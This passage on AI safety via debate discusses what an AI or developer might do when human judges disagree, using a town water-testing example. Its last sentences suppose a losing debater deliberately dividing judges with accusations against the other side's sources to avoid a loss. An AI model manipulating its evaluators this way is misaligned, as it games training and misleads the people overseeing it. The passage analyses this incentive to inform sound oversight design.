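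When judges still disagree, a developer may not need a verdict. Irving and Askell suggest that when a question hinges on human disagreement, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. In the water case, the town could hand out bottled water while an independent laboratory runs tests. During training, a developer could reward neither debater when judges diverge. But a debater who expected to lose would then have a reason to divide the judges, and an accusation against the other side's sources might be enough to divide them.
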